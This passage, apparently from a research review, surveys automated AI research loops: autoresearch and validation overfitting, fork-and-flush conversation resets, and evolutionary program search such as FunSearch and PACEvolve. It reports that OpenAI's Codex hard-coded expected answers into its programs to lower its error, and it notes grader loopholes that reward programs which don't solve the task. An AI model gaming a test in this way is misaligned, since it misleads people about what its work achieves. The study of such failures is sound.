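The studies disagree partly because they differ in what they count as an independent test. Bertran and colleagues drew their held-out examples from the same source as the validation examples, while He and colleagues mostly switched to a related benchmark. An agent could truly improve a model at GSM8K's maths problems but do little for science questions, and He and colleagues would count that against the agent. But this can't be the whole explanation, because only 42% of the gain on the instruction task carried over to its blind test, which used the same kind of task and the same judging procedure as the loop.

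The amount of validation data may matter too. With 500 prompts, the sampling error on a 40% win rate is about 2.2 percentage points. With 5,000 examples, the smallest validation set that Bertran and colleagues used, it would be about 0.7. A loop that keeps whatever scores higher will keep some edits that scored well by luck, and more of them when the score is noisy. Two versions tested on the same prompts share some of this error, so these figures overstate the noise in comparing them, but a smaller validation set still makes the comparison noisier.

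Other agents have shown the same weakness on different tasks. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites earlier experiments on Kaggle-style machine-learning competitions, in which choosing the final entry by its test score instead of its validation score would have raised the share of medal-winning results by 9 to 13 percentage points. Nobody can do that in a real competition, but the difference shows how much the agents lose by selecting by validation score.

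An agent can also cheat outright. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) used such a loop to build a program that identifies Quran verses in speech transcripts. OpenAI's Codex averaged an error of 0.007 over three runs, and Claude Code averaged 0.078 over another three. Codex did this largely by writing the answers for particular recordings into its code, with 19 to 41 verse numbers per program. In a second round, the researchers added a hidden test set and told the agents about it, stopped showing them the expected answers, and isolated the runs from one another. The memorized answers disappeared. Codex still did better on the hidden test, with an error of 0.085 to Claude Code's 0.121, so its earlier programs had also contained a good general method. Because the researchers made all the changes at once, it is unclear which of them stopped the cheating.

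### Steering the proposals

He and colleagues' remedy has three parts. The first favours rare kinds of change. At each iteration the model writes eight candidate edits, and each candidate gets the weight

w = exp(−ln(p) / τ),

where p is the share of its kind among the last 20 accepted edits and τ controls how strong the preference is. They set τ to 1, which reduces the formula to 1/p. Suppose 10 of the last 20 edits changed the schedule and 2 changed the architecture. A schedule candidate then has weight 2 and an architecture candidate has weight 10. If seven of the eight candidates change the schedule and one changes the architecture, the system picks the architecture change with probability 10 / (7 × 2 + 10), or 42%. Without weights it would be 12.5%.

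If all eight candidates change the schedule, the weights can't lead to a different kind of edit. The formula also gives an infinite weight to any kind that is missing from the last 20 edits, so a working version needs a minimum value for p. *Pro² Agent* (2026), a later research system, avoids infinite weights by dividing a target's priority by the number of past attempts plus one. It counts failed attempts as well as successes, so a target moves down the queue after several failed experiments.

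The second part rejects near-duplicates. The system stores embeddings of the last 200 accepted descriptions and discards any candidate whose cosine similarity to one of them exceeds 0.85 (a value of 1 means the embeddings point the same way). This happens before training, so a discarded candidate doesn't use up a five-minute run. But because the system stores only accepted edits, it won't stop the agent from retrying a failed idea.

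In the third part, the system subtracts the audited gain from the in-loop gain every ten iterations. If the difference exceeds a threshold set for that task, the system restores the last version of the code within the threshold and tells the model it has done so, without revealing any numbers. These rollbacks happened 2.7 times per run on average. The blind test matters because the audit influences which versions are kept, so a system could come to fit the audit as well.

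### What helped

He and colleagues compared these parts with simpler changes to the loop. They also adapted two methods from self-play training, Li and colleagues' memory of past questions and Mishra's reward for rarely visited clusters, to work on edit descriptions. The table gives in-loop gain relative to plain autoresearch, and each ratio is the share of that gain that carried over. All figures are averages over the four tasks.

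| Change to the loop | In-loop gain | Audited ratio | Blind ratio | Fall in clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 68% |
| Higher temperature | 0.94 | 0.46 | – | 61% |
| Written reflection at every step | 0.97 | 0.48 | – | 59% |
| Li and colleagues' memory, adapted | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 39% |
| Mishra's cluster reward, adapted | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 34% |
| Returning the version with the best audit score | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 66% |
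| Reverting after a bad audit | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 55% |
| Favouring rare kinds and rejecting near-duplicates | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 28% |
| All three parts | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 21% |

Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.2 did little to produce new ideas. At a higher temperature, the model may suggest a different warm-up period but still be just as likely to suggest one. The picture loops similarly still moved among the same motifs at a higher temperature. Asking the model to write a reflection on its progress before each step didn't help much either. The reflection comes from the same model and draws on the same history, so it has no obvious source of new ideas.

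Reverting edits after a bad audit raised the audited ratio from 0.44 to 0.67 but left most of the narrowing in place, because the same model then proposed the next edit with the same tendencies. The two parts that steer proposals reached 0.71 without using the audit. This is the study's best evidence that narrowing contributes to the gap, because the researchers changed the variety of the edits and transfer improved.

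The full system, with all three parts, had a ratio of 0.79 on the audit and 0.74 on the blind data. The ratio fell by 0.03 to 0.05 for every method for which He and colleagues give both figures, including methods that never read the audit, so there is little sign that the full system had fitted itself to the audit. Its in-loop gain was almost the same as plain autoresearch's, so its independent gain was about 1.8 times as large. Random edits transferred just as well, but their in-loop gain was only half as large.

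The separate effects are less certain than the combined effect. He and colleagues had predicted that rejecting near-duplicates would reduce the narrowing only modestly and that favouring rare kinds would do more, but the duplicate filter did more. The fall in clusters shrank from 68% to 39% with the filter alone, and to 46% with the preference for rare kinds alone. The filter has an advantage on this measure because both it and the cluster count compare embeddings of the same descriptions.

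Two results on the filter are also hard to reconcile. When the researchers loosened it on the instruction task until it rejected almost nothing, the audited ratio fell from 0.80 to 0.51. When they removed it completely, the ratio averaged 0.74 over the four tasks. If the instruction task drops to 0.51 without the filter, the other three would have to average 0.82, which is better than the 0.78 they reach with it. Chance differences between runs might account for some of this, but the filter's own effect remains unclear.

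### How far this goes

The narrowing appeared with all three proposer models and was most severe with Llama. It also appeared when He and colleagues replaced autoresearch's editing code with Aider, another coding agent. With Aider, the full remedy raised the audited ratio on the instruction task from 0.48 to 0.76.

Running longer did not correct the problem. After 1,000 iterations on the instruction task, the audited ratio had fallen to 0.31 for plain autoresearch, compared with 0.74 for the full remedy. With an 8-billion-parameter model instead of the 1-billion one, the ratios at iteration 300 were 0.44 and 0.77. Each figure comes from a single run, so these results are indications at best. In a small test outside machine learning, an agent tried to speed up a data-processing program, and the number of clusters fell from 11 to 5 within 150 iterations.

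All the main experiments trained or prompted small models on one GPU, with five minutes per attempt and three to five runs per setting. Such short runs may favour edits that speed up early learning but matter less in longer runs. Every task had a score that a program could compute in minutes. Much research has no such score, and the third part of the remedy needs two. The nine kinds of change are specific to machine learning, so anyone applying the method to chemistry or theorem proving would need new ones.

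More variety doesn't necessarily produce better results. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, gave nine methods 24 hours each to improve Karpathy's training program, which started at about 0.991 bits per byte (lower is better). A language model that could adjust only 14 settings searched the narrowest region and barely improved the score, to 0.990. Random search, the most varied method, reached only 0.987, and 56% of its attempts ran out of memory. TPE, a classical tuning algorithm that uses past trials to estimate where good settings lie, reached 0.977.

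Claude Opus 4.6 matched TPE when it could edit the code freely. The best result, 0.974, came from a hybrid in which a classical optimizer proposed every trial and Claude could override 30% of them. This suggests that another way to handle a loop that has drifted into adjusting numbers is to leave most of that work to an algorithm that does it well. It also partly vindicates Karpathy's critics, although a tuner restricted to 14 settings can't create a new layer.

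*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six research agents, all running on GPT-5.4, on 18 machine-learning tasks. On held-out tests, Autoresearch almost tied with the best agent, the tree-searching version of The AI Scientist. The number of different solutions an agent tried had no significant association with its final result. This conflicts with He and colleagues' findings less than it first appears to, because Zou and colleagues grouped solutions by their code, not by the purpose of each edit, and their runs lasted 100 steps. On He and colleagues' instruction task, the gap at iteration 60 was less than a third of the gap at iteration 300.

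Zou and colleagues found that making one small change after another worked well where many small changes help, but stalled where few do. They then built an agent that begins this way and starts exploring several branches when it stops finding improvements. It outperformed all six other agents.

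## Multi-day research runs and the effect of a fresh start

The agents that He and colleagues studied got a new score every few minutes. Other research agents work on one problem for days, and a run that settles early on a poor approach can waste most of that time. To measure how much this matters, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026, *Fork-and-Flush*) gave one agent the same task eight times, with the same model and the same starting point.

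The task, p171, comes from a programming contest. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also used it. The agent writes a program that must visit 40 squares of a 20-by-20 grid in a given order, using as few actions as possible. The program can move one square, slide until something blocks the way, or place and remove blocks. Each of the eight runs had a budget of 10,000 credits, about $100 of model use, and the median run took 80 hours.

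All eight runs stalled for long stretches, and their best scores ranged from 68.3 to 100.0, where 100 matches a reference solution. More computing mostly didn't close the gaps, which suggests that the lower-scoring runs weren't just slower. Cai and colleagues suspected that the runs were refining different kinds of solution.

### A map of solutions

To check this, they took up to 51 evenly spaced submissions from each run and had a language model rewrite each program as a specification. The specification included the algorithm and every numerical setting but left out variable names and code layout, because programs from the same run often share those. The model then compared specifications in groups of three and judged which were most similar in method.

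An algorithm placed each submission as a point on a two-dimensional map. If the model judged program A to be more like B than like C, A's point should lie closer to B's than to C's. The algorithm searched for the layout that satisfied as many of these judgements as possible. Each task had about 6,000 judgements, a fifth of which were held out for testing. On average across five tasks, the map agreed with 85% of the held-out judgements, compared with 50% for random guessing. A rule based only on which run each program came from got 56%, though it had to guess whenever all three programs came from the same run.

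On the map for p171, each run's submissions mostly stayed in one region, and the eight runs occupied five such regions. Cai and colleagues call these regions idea basins, by analogy with gradient descent, which follows a slope downhill and can end in a valley that isn't the deepest. The picture loops also stayed among a few motifs, with nothing to reward leaving them, but these agents mostly stayed in their basins even though their score rewarded leaving.

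The pattern was weaker on some tasks. In AHC014, a contest about drawing rectangles on a grid of dots, the two best runs shared one basin and the rest shared another. In job scheduling, the basins overlapped, the runs moved freely between them, and the final scores differed little.

The 85% measures how well a flat map reproduces one model's judgements. The same model wrote the specifications and compared them, so a misreading of the code could affect both the judgements used for fitting and those held back. An expert might also group the programs differently. The borders of the basins come from k-means and may not mark real gaps, like the borders of the 12 motifs in the picture loops. A second mapping method agreed with 83% of the held-back judgements and gave a similar layout with blurrier borders. The wide spread of final scores is the firmer finding because it doesn't depend on any map.

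### Same files, new conversation

The proposed remedy treats an agent's state as two parts, its workspace and its conversation. Flushing deletes the conversation but keeps the workspace. Forking copies the workspace so several agents can continue from it separately. In each round, four agents start from the same files with empty conversations, and after a fixed amount of spending, the one with the highest score continues alone. A fresh agent has to work out from the code what its predecessor was doing, without being told the reasons.

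The first round starts from empty workspaces, and later rounds begin when the run has spent 33% and 66% of its budget. Each branch gets about 6%. For 10,000 credits, this gives the following schedule:

| Stage | Credits | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Four agents start from nothing | 4 × 600 | 2,400 |
| The best continues alone | 900 | 3,300 |
| Four fresh agents on copies of its files | 4 × 600 | 5,700 |
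| The best continues alone | 900 | 6,600 |
| Four fresh agents on copies of its files | 4 × 600 | 9,000 |
| The best continues alone | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Across all rounds, the three losing branches in each round use 5,400 of the 10,000 credits, leaving 4,600 for the line of work that leads to the final program. A single run puts all 10,000 into one line, while the best of four separate runs gets only 2,500.

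The appendix confirms the 6% per branch but lists exceptions. Some runs on the two most expensive tasks had a single later round, at 50% of the budget. In one polyomino run, the last round came at 71%, perhaps because the system can step in only when the agent finishes a working session. Cai and colleagues first tried waiting for progress to stall, but 15 of 25 early runs used up their budgets before that trigger fired.

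### Thirteen tasks, equal budgets

The 13 tasks include packing polyominoes (shapes made of unit squares) into a small rectangle, tracing groundwater pollution from well readings, and training a tiny image classifier. Budgets ranged from 6,000 to 100,000 credits, or $60 to $1,000. All runs used the coding agent GitHub Copilot CLI, with GPT-5.6-terra for 11 tasks and GPT-5.5 for the other two. Fork-and-flush had five runs on each task except the classifier, which had four. It was compared with single runs on the same budget and with the best of four runs on a quarter of that budget each.

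To average over tasks, Cai and colleagues rescaled the scores on each task so that the worst run counts as 0 and the best as 1. Fork-and-flush averaged 0.78, compared with 0.47 for a single run and 0.54 for the best of four. They report improvements of 66.0% and 44.4%, but these percentages depend on the rescaling. A rise from 72.59 to 72.81 on one task can count for as much as a rise from 24.6 to 49.5 on another.

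With so few runs, many of the individual comparisons are uncertain. On p171 the mean rose from 84.3 to 92.8, but the single runs varied so much that the difference is only about 1.6 standard errors. The consistency across tasks is more convincing, since fork-and-flush had a higher mean than the single run on 12 of 13 tasks and than the best of four on all 13. If fork-and-flush and the single run were equally likely to have the higher mean on each task, fork-and-flush would lead on at least 12 of 13 about once in 600 attempts.

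The exception was LWE-rec, in which the agent tries to break 200 small encryption puzzles of increasing difficulty. The agent solved 155.3 on average in single runs, compared with 144.6 with fork-and-flush and 141.1 in the best of four.

The budgets were equal only in model tokens. The agents' own programs use no credits while they run, and on some tasks one search lasted up to two days. Four branches can run four such searches at once, so fork-and-flush may have used more computing power than a single run. That would not explain its lead over the best of four, which could also run four searches at once.

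### Clearing, branching, or both

Cai and colleagues tested each half of the method separately on the 11 cheaper tasks to find out which half matters. One version cleared the conversation at each round but continued with only one agent. The other branched into four agents that all kept the conversation. The table shows mean scores on six of the tasks and the rescaled average for all 11.

| Task | Single run | Clearing only | Branching only | Both |
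|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles (AHC014) | 23.7 | 23.0 | 24.6 | 57.5 |
| Grid moves (p171) | 84.3 | 79.7 | 86.7 | 92.8 |
| Another contest task (p150) | 123.5 | 160.8 | 128.6 | 129.7 |
| Job scheduling | 9.66 | 10.00 | 10.43 | 10.33 |
| Ordering 1,000 items | 24.6 | 40.7 | 30.1 | 49.5 |
| Encryption puzzles (LWE-rec) | 155.3 | 148.4 | 147.0 | 144.6 |
| Average of 11 tasks | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.71 |

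Clearing is riskier than branching. It raised the mean score on six of the 11 tasks and lowered it on five, while branching alone raised it on ten. On AHC014, neither had much effect alone, but together they more than doubled the score.

A simple model shows how that can happen. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of four averages about 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose agents that keep the conversation average 80 with a standard deviation of 2, while fresh agents average 76 with a standard deviation of 10. The best of four would then average about 82 for the agents that keep the conversation and about 86 for the fresh ones. These numbers are invented, but they show how a fresh start can lower the average result and still improve the outcome when someone picks the best.

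On the encryption task, by contrast, clearing the conversation lowered the score even when one agent kept the whole budget, so the conversation may have contained something useful that wasn't in the files. *SwarmResearch* (Virk, Edds and colleagues, 2026) allows for this possibility by running two kinds of agent. Explorers start with an empty conversation and look for new approaches, while optimizers inherit the conversation of the agent whose program they are refining. The system matched or beat earlier ones on 13 of 15 tasks, but the paper reports only one run per task and no separate test of this feature.

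Telling agents to change their approach had no visible benefit. In each later round, two of the four branches were told to choose a different approach and not to tune the existing one. One of those two had the highest score in 81 of 178 rounds, or 46%, compared with 50% expected by chance. This measures only which branch scored highest, so the agents may still have tried different things.

Cai and colleagues had tried other schedules on some of these tasks, so they could have fitted the method to those tasks. But the gain from using both halves was 0.26 on the five original tasks and, judging by their averages, about the same on the other six.

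### One branch that left

The clearest example of an escape comes from polyomino packing. Cai and colleagues measured moves on the map in units of the median distance between consecutive submissions in a single run. After the first quarter of the budget, no single run moved more than 4.4 units at once. At the 71% mark of one fork-and-flush run, three of the four fresh agents moved at most one unit. The fourth agent's first submission landed 43 units away in another basin, and that agent won the round. Its later steps were at most 5.2 units. The run finished at 93.9, compared with a median of 84.6 for single runs.

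The 43-unit jump is partly an artifact of the mapping method, which tends to exaggerate the gaps between clusters. The second method put the jump at 10 units, still more than twice the largest step in any single run. Three of the four agents stayed where they were, so clearing the conversation doesn't guarantee a new idea. The old program is still in the workspace, and the obvious next step is to improve it. In other runs no branch left its basin, but the final score was higher than those of the single runs, so some of the benefit must come from better refinement within a basin.

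### Why summaries did not reopen the search

The single runs had not kept their full histories either, because Copilot CLI compacts long conversations. Cai and colleagues point out that this might have weakened the influence of earlier reasoning, but the runs still stalled and stayed in their basins.

The summaries' contents suggest why. According to GitHub, compaction starts when the conversation fills about 80% of the context. The model then summarizes the goals, the work done, key technical details, important files and planned next steps, and the current to-do list also carries over. An agent that has spent two days tuning a poor solver will probably resume with a plan to tune it further. GitHub recommends starting a new session when work has gone in the wrong direction. Nobody removed the planned steps from the summaries to test this explanation, but in the ablation, complete clearing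 averaged 0.55 and compaction averaged 0.45.

Anthropic had found compaction insufficient for a different reason. While building large applications, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up early as it approached what it took to be its context limit, even after compaction. Full resets with a written handover solved the problem. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly did not do this, and Anthropic dropped the resets. However, a model that can finish a known job without resets could still get stuck when searching for a better method.

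Tan and colleagues tested resets more directly, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They took agents that had stalled on AHC014 and, from the same state, either let them continue or started them afresh. Over the next 30 proposals per agent, a single agent improved its best score by 1.6% if it continued and 4.5% if it started afresh. The gains were 1.9% and 7.0% for four separate agents, and 1.4% and 9.2% for four agents that could see one another's programs. Fresh starts cost 51 to 62% as much as continuing, because shorter conversations are cheaper to reread. Each figure averages only three repeats, and the 9.2% has a standard deviation of 6.9 points.

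As the team's runs on AHC014 stalled before the first reset, a typical edit shrank from about 150 lines to 30, and the reasoning behind it from about 28,000 tokens to 7,000. On another task, making a program run in fewer cycles on a simulated processor, single agents produced no new program in 532 of 763 turns. In nearly all of those turns, they read at most one file and declared that they had reached a limit. One agent declared this at 1,710 cycles but later got down to 1,644, and the team with resets reached 1,077. Here the history led agents to stop trying, whereas models in the running-sum test repeated their mistakes.

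### What is worth remembering

The two studies differed in how much they discarded. Tan and colleagues deleted the conversation, earlier programs and their scores, keeping only the best program, while Cai and colleagues kept the whole workspace. Both groups saw gains, but neither compared the two approaches on the same runs.

A third study suggests that some history is valuable. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of fitting past attempts into a limited context, using three models and two machine-learning benchmarks. The baseline kept the latest attempts in full and dropped older ones. Replacing the older attempts with a running summary improved results by only 0.3% on average. Keeping a short separate record of every attempt, which the agent could open in full, improved them by 8.6%. This method had the best results in all six combinations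 of model and benchmark. It kept an average of 42 past attempts in view, compared with 6 for the baseline, and used about a third less text.

Those agents did better when they could see more of their past, which seems to contradict the reset studies. The reason may be that a list of methods and scores contains no plan, while a conversation or a running summary usually does. With only the list, an agent can avoid repeating a failed experiment without being committed to the next step of an old plan. This is a guess, since Tam and colleagues never tested an empty history, but it would be sensible to try clearing the conversation while keeping a record of each experiment.

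### When runs differ most

Branching is worthwhile only if the branches reach different results. Cai and colleagues propose that this happens mainly on tasks of medium difficulty, since every run succeeds on an easy task and fails on one that is too hard. Their 13 tasks were too expensive to repeat at many levels of difficulty, so they tested the idea on a logic problem called MAX-3-SAT.

The problem has V variables, each true or false, and about 6V clauses. A clause lists three conditions and is satisfied if at least one holds. A random assignment misses all three with probability 1/8, so it leaves about 6V/8 clauses unsatisfied. Three Qwen3.5 models, with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, tried to leave as few as possible. For each run, the score was

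h = (u_random − u_model) / (u_random − u_solver),

where u is the number of unsatisfied clauses and the solver is a strong conventional program. With 1,000 variables, a random assignment leaves about 750. If the solver leaves 50 and the model 400, then h = 350/700 = 0.5.

The number of variables ranged from 10 to 100,000, with 8 to 32 runs for each model and size. The runs agreed closely when the average score was near 0 or near 1 and differed most in between. A curve fitted to the results peaked at 0.497.

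Some of that shape is arithmetic, because scores between 0 and 1 with average a cannot have a standard deviation above √(a(1 − a)). This limit is 0.5 for an average of 0.5, but only 0.22 for an average of 0.95. Scores here could fall slightly outside that range, but a peak near the middle would be likely for almost any task scored this way. The experiment also includes no map of the solutions, so it can't show that the runs differed because they were in different basins. It does support the claim that choosing among four continuations gains little when all four would get about the same score.

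### The score that picks the winner

Every round of fork-and-flush relies on the grader to pick the right branch. This is fairly safe for polyomino packing, because the program can measure the area of a packing exactly. Where scores are noisy and the four branches are equally good, the winner's score will overstate its quality by about one standard deviation of the noise, by the same calculation as before. The final result is also the highest score the run got from the grader, which makes it an in-loop score for most of the tasks. He and colleagues found that less than half of such gains carried over, so there is reason for caution about results on tasks with less exact scoring than packing.

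In *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026), agents also improved more often when their conversations were reset after a stall. The paper reports that several graders from earlier work had loopholes and gave high scores to programs that didn't solve the intended task. On a signal-processing problem, the paper's own system scored 0.926 with the original grader and 0.795 with a corrected one, and its lead over the next best system shrank from 0.103 to 0.016. In fork-and-flush, a branch that found such a loophole would probably win its round, and all four agents in the next round would start from its files.

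## Evolutionary program search: when to backtrack

Fork-and-flush develops one program at a time, while evolutionary program search keeps a store of programs. At each step, the system puts a few stored programs into a prompt, a language model writes a new one, a grader runs and scores it, and the system adds it to the store. A change to one program is usually called a mutation, and a combination of two or more is called a crossover (*EvoMaestro*, 2026). Classical evolutionary search makes these changes at random. A language model can use what it learned from code in training, but its biases then shape everything in the store.

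### From cap sets to chip design

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a loop of this kind used on open problems. One was the cap set problem, where the goal is to find the largest set of points with no three on a line, on a grid with three positions per dimension. People wrote the program that builds the set point by point, and the model wrote only the function that decides which point to try next.

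Each prompt contained two stored versions of that function, labelled version 0 and version 1, with the lower-scoring one first. An empty version 2 followed for the model to fill in. In the running-sum test, a history of mistakes led to more mistakes. FunSearch probably benefits from the same tendency, because it shows the model a history that improves.

FunSearch generated on the order of a million programs per problem. In eight dimensions, it found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any known before, though only 4 of 140 runs reached that size. It also found a rule for packing items into bins as they arrive. With 100,000 items, the rule used 0.03% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79% for a standard rule. Some of the progress depended on the researchers, who noticed a symmetry in one of the programs, restricted the search to symmetric solutions, and got a better result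 on a related problem.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies the same idea to code in any programming language. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the system has helped solve problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and improved the known lower bounds for Ramsey numbers. It also proposed a circuit that Google built into its next AI chips, and it cut surplus disk writes in Google's Spanner database by 20%. The grader can check a cap set or a bound exactly, which leaves little room for the gap He and colleagues measured between in-loop and independent scores.

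### Islands

A single store of programs can behave like Pólya's urn, because the system picks high-scoring programs more often and the descendants of one early success can crowd out everything else. FunSearch therefore divides its programs among separate populations called islands, and each prompt uses programs from only one island. Every four hours, it deletes all the programs on the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest. Each emptied island then restarts from the best program of a randomly chosen surviving island.

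These replacements also gradually undo the islands' separation. Suppose there are ten islands and luck alone decides which survive. Each reset then has a 16% chance of giving two randomly chosen islands a common ancestor, so on average they share one after about six resets, or roughly a day. Differences in score would probably make this happen sooner.

Another method, MAP-Elites, protects variety within an island. *RankEvolve* (2026), which searches for document-retrieval algorithms, gives each island a grid whose axes are code length and edit distance from the rest of the population. A new program enters a cell only if the cell is empty or the program outscores the current occupant, so a short, odd program can survive alongside a long one that scores better. But He et al. found that edit distance can stay high while the kinds of change become less varied, so a full grid doesn't guarantee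 a variety of ideas.

### A prompt full of failures

FunSearch could make a million attempts because each took little compute. Newer systems aim for about a thousand, and many show the model its earlier attempts. In *PACEvolve*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran more than 200 searches, many of them at Google, to find out why such systems get stuck.

Most attempts fail, so a system that adds a summary of every attempt to the prompt soon fills it with failures. Yan and colleagues argue that the model then keeps proposing variants of the same ideas, even when the results suggest those ideas don't work. In ten runs on an equation-finding task, runs that didn't find a good solution early rarely found one later.

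That pattern alone doesn't prove the explanation. Some runs may have found the right form of equation early by luck, and in an urn model early luck also persists without any misleading history. The ablations are a better test because they change what the model reads.

Separate evidence suggests that these searches return to code they have already discarded. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) analysed 121 runs of four evolutionary systems. In the median run, about 30% of the lines the model added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier in the same lineage, typically five iterations before. In 118 of the runs, this share rose as the run went on. Some matches may be lines common to many programs, but that would not obviously explain the rise.

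Much of the late work also went into adjusting numbers. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical tasks and gave a classical optimizer 24 attempts to tune their numerical settings. The tuned program matched or beat the run's final best score in 13 of the 15 cases where they compared the two.

### Ideas, experiments and a list of failures

PACEvolve stores ideas separately from experiments. "Add momentum to the optimizer" is an idea, and a particular momentum setting is an experiment under it. In each round, the model proposes three ideas. Another model call compares each with the stored ideas and merges it with any that it matches. The model then chooses one idea, designs a concrete experiment and writes the code. After the test, PACEvolve stores a summary of the result under that idea. Twenty momentum settings therefore count as one idea, whereas a plain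 list would show twenty entries.

The system prunes both ideas and experiments. When an idea has more than 20 experiments, the model condenses them into a short note on the best result, what worked and what didn't. When there are more than five ideas, it drops the least promising. The model also checks new proposals against a permanent log of rejected ideas and experiments so that it doesn't test a bad idea again. Tam and colleagues likewise got their best results with a short record of every attempt.

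The model makes all these decisions itself, and only the score comes from outside. If a good idea fails because of a bug in its code, the model may drop it, and the logged failure will then make another attempt less likely. This error can persist after the experiment that caused it, like the false rules in agent memory.

### Measuring a stall

Pruning removes ideas that do badly. It can't help when the best idea so far is itself a dead end, so PACEvolve also watches for stalls and goes back when one occurs. If the best error falls from s_old to s_new and the target is r, the relative progress is

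R = (s_old − s_new) / (s_old − r),

the share of the remaining gap that the step closed. With a target of 0, a fall from 0.10 to 0.08 gives R = 0.02/0.10 = 0.2. A fall from 0.0010 to 0.0008 also gives 0.2, so the measure works at any scale. A generation without improvement gives R = 0.

The system keeps a moving average of these values,

m_new = β × m_old + (1 − β) × R,

where β determines how slowly it forgets. With β = 0.9 and a previous average of 0.05, the step above gives 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.065. If nothing improves after that, the average shrinks by a tenth each generation. With a threshold of 0.03, it stands at 0.031 after seven generations and 0.028 after eight, so the eighth triggers a return.

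That threshold is only for illustration. Yan and colleagues used β = 0.85 and a threshold of 0.001, which make the search wait longer before backtracking. Starting from an average of 0.065, it would backtrack after 26 generations without improvement.

The formula needs a target, which is easy to set for an error but harder for a running time. Suppose a program speeds up from 1.00 to 0.95 milliseconds and can't go below 0.90. It has closed half the real gap, but with a target of 0 the formula counts this as only 5% of the gap. Near such a limit, the system would treat the search as stalled too soon.

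When the average falls below the threshold, the agent returns to an earlier state and loses the context it has built up since. It picks the state at random, strongly favoring early ones. If the chance of choosing iteration t is proportional to 1/t^1.5, as the paper's exponent of 1.5 suggests, a run at iteration 500 has about a 79% chance of returning to one of its first ten iterations, which is close to starting over.

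### Going back or borrowing

With several islands, a stalled one can also borrow from another through crossover. To choose, the system compares the share of the original gap that each island has closed. Let a be this share for the stalled island, b the share for the other, and S = 1 − |a − b| their similarity. For two islands, the weights are

backtrack: max(0, a − b) + S(1 − a)(1 − b)

borrow: max(0, b − a) + S × a × b,

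and the chance of each action is proportional to its weight.

| Stalled island (a) | Other island (b) | Chance of backtracking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 99% |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 83% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1% |

An island that has fallen behind another mostly borrows from it, while an island that is ahead mostly backtracks. If both have made little progress, the system favors backtracking because there is little worth borrowing. If both have done well, it favors borrowing because their solutions may combine well.

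The rule works less well when errors shrink by many powers of ten. Suppose both islands start with an error of 1, the stalled one has reached 0.0001, and the other has reached only 0.01. Their shares are 0.9999 and 0.99, so the formula rates both as successful and nearly equal. The stalled island then borrows 99% of the time from an island whose error is a hundred times larger. Errors on the main benchmark fell far below these values, so the two-island version may have done little backtracking once a search was going well.

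### What the tests found

The task in that benchmark is to find the equation behind the motion of a simulated oscillator. Yan and colleagues compared PACEvolve with LLM-SR, an earlier equation-finding system, and with three open-source program-search systems: OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve. Each system had ten runs of 1,000 iterations with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the main model, and iterations after a return counted towards the limit. The scores are base-10 logarithms of the error, so −6 means an error of one millionth and lower is better.

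| System | Best run | Mean | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-SR | −4.80 | −4.06 | −3.62 |
| CodeEvolve | −7.26 | −4.97 | −3.99 |
| ShinkaEvolve | −6.35 | −5.35 | −3.42 |
| OpenEvolve | −7.11 | −5.40 | −4.02 |
| PACEvolve, one island | −8.23 | −5.87 | −4.71 |
| PACEvolve, two islands | −8.24 | −6.11 | −4.73 |

PACEvolve with two islands had a typical error about a fifth of OpenEvolve's. However, the runs vary so much that the difference in means is only about 1.5 standard errors, estimated from the gap between the best and worst runs, and all the runs concern a single equation. PACEvolve's lead in every column is encouraging, but it doesn't establish how large the advantage is.

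The second test was to speed up 16 GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out a neural network's calculations. The two-island version matched or beat ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve on 14 of them and OpenEvolve on 15. Chance played a part here too. On the kernel for VGG16, an image-recognition network, the one-island version's code ran in 2.16 milliseconds and the two-island version's in 3.80.

PACEvolve also worked on Modded NanoGPT, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had already reduced the time from about 2,700 seconds to 142.8. PACEvolve reduced it to 140.2 through faster data loading, a new way to initialize some connections, better numerical settings and a different schedule for the length of training texts. But no other search system was given the same task, so we can't tell from this result whether backtracking was responsible.

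The ablations on the oscillator task are more informative about that. Yan and colleagues started with a version that only appended summaries, then added one part at a time and ran each version ten times. Organizing and pruning the history improved the average and the best runs, which supports their diagnosis, but the worst runs still made little progress. Backtracking eliminated those poor runs but made the best ones slightly worse, because it uses iterations on exploration that a successful run doesn't need. Adding the second island and the rule for borrowing raised the average again, but they were added together, so the gain may come entirely from having two islands.

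A follow-up, *PACEvolve++* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026), trains a smaller model during the search to propose and select ideas, while a stronger model writes the code. It found good solutions faster on tasks such as balancing the load across processors. But past attempts now also influence the search through the smaller model's weights, which clearing the context doesn't reset. The new training method aims to keep the smaller model's proposals from collapsing to a narrow range, as they could under earlier methods.

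### By the clock or after a stall

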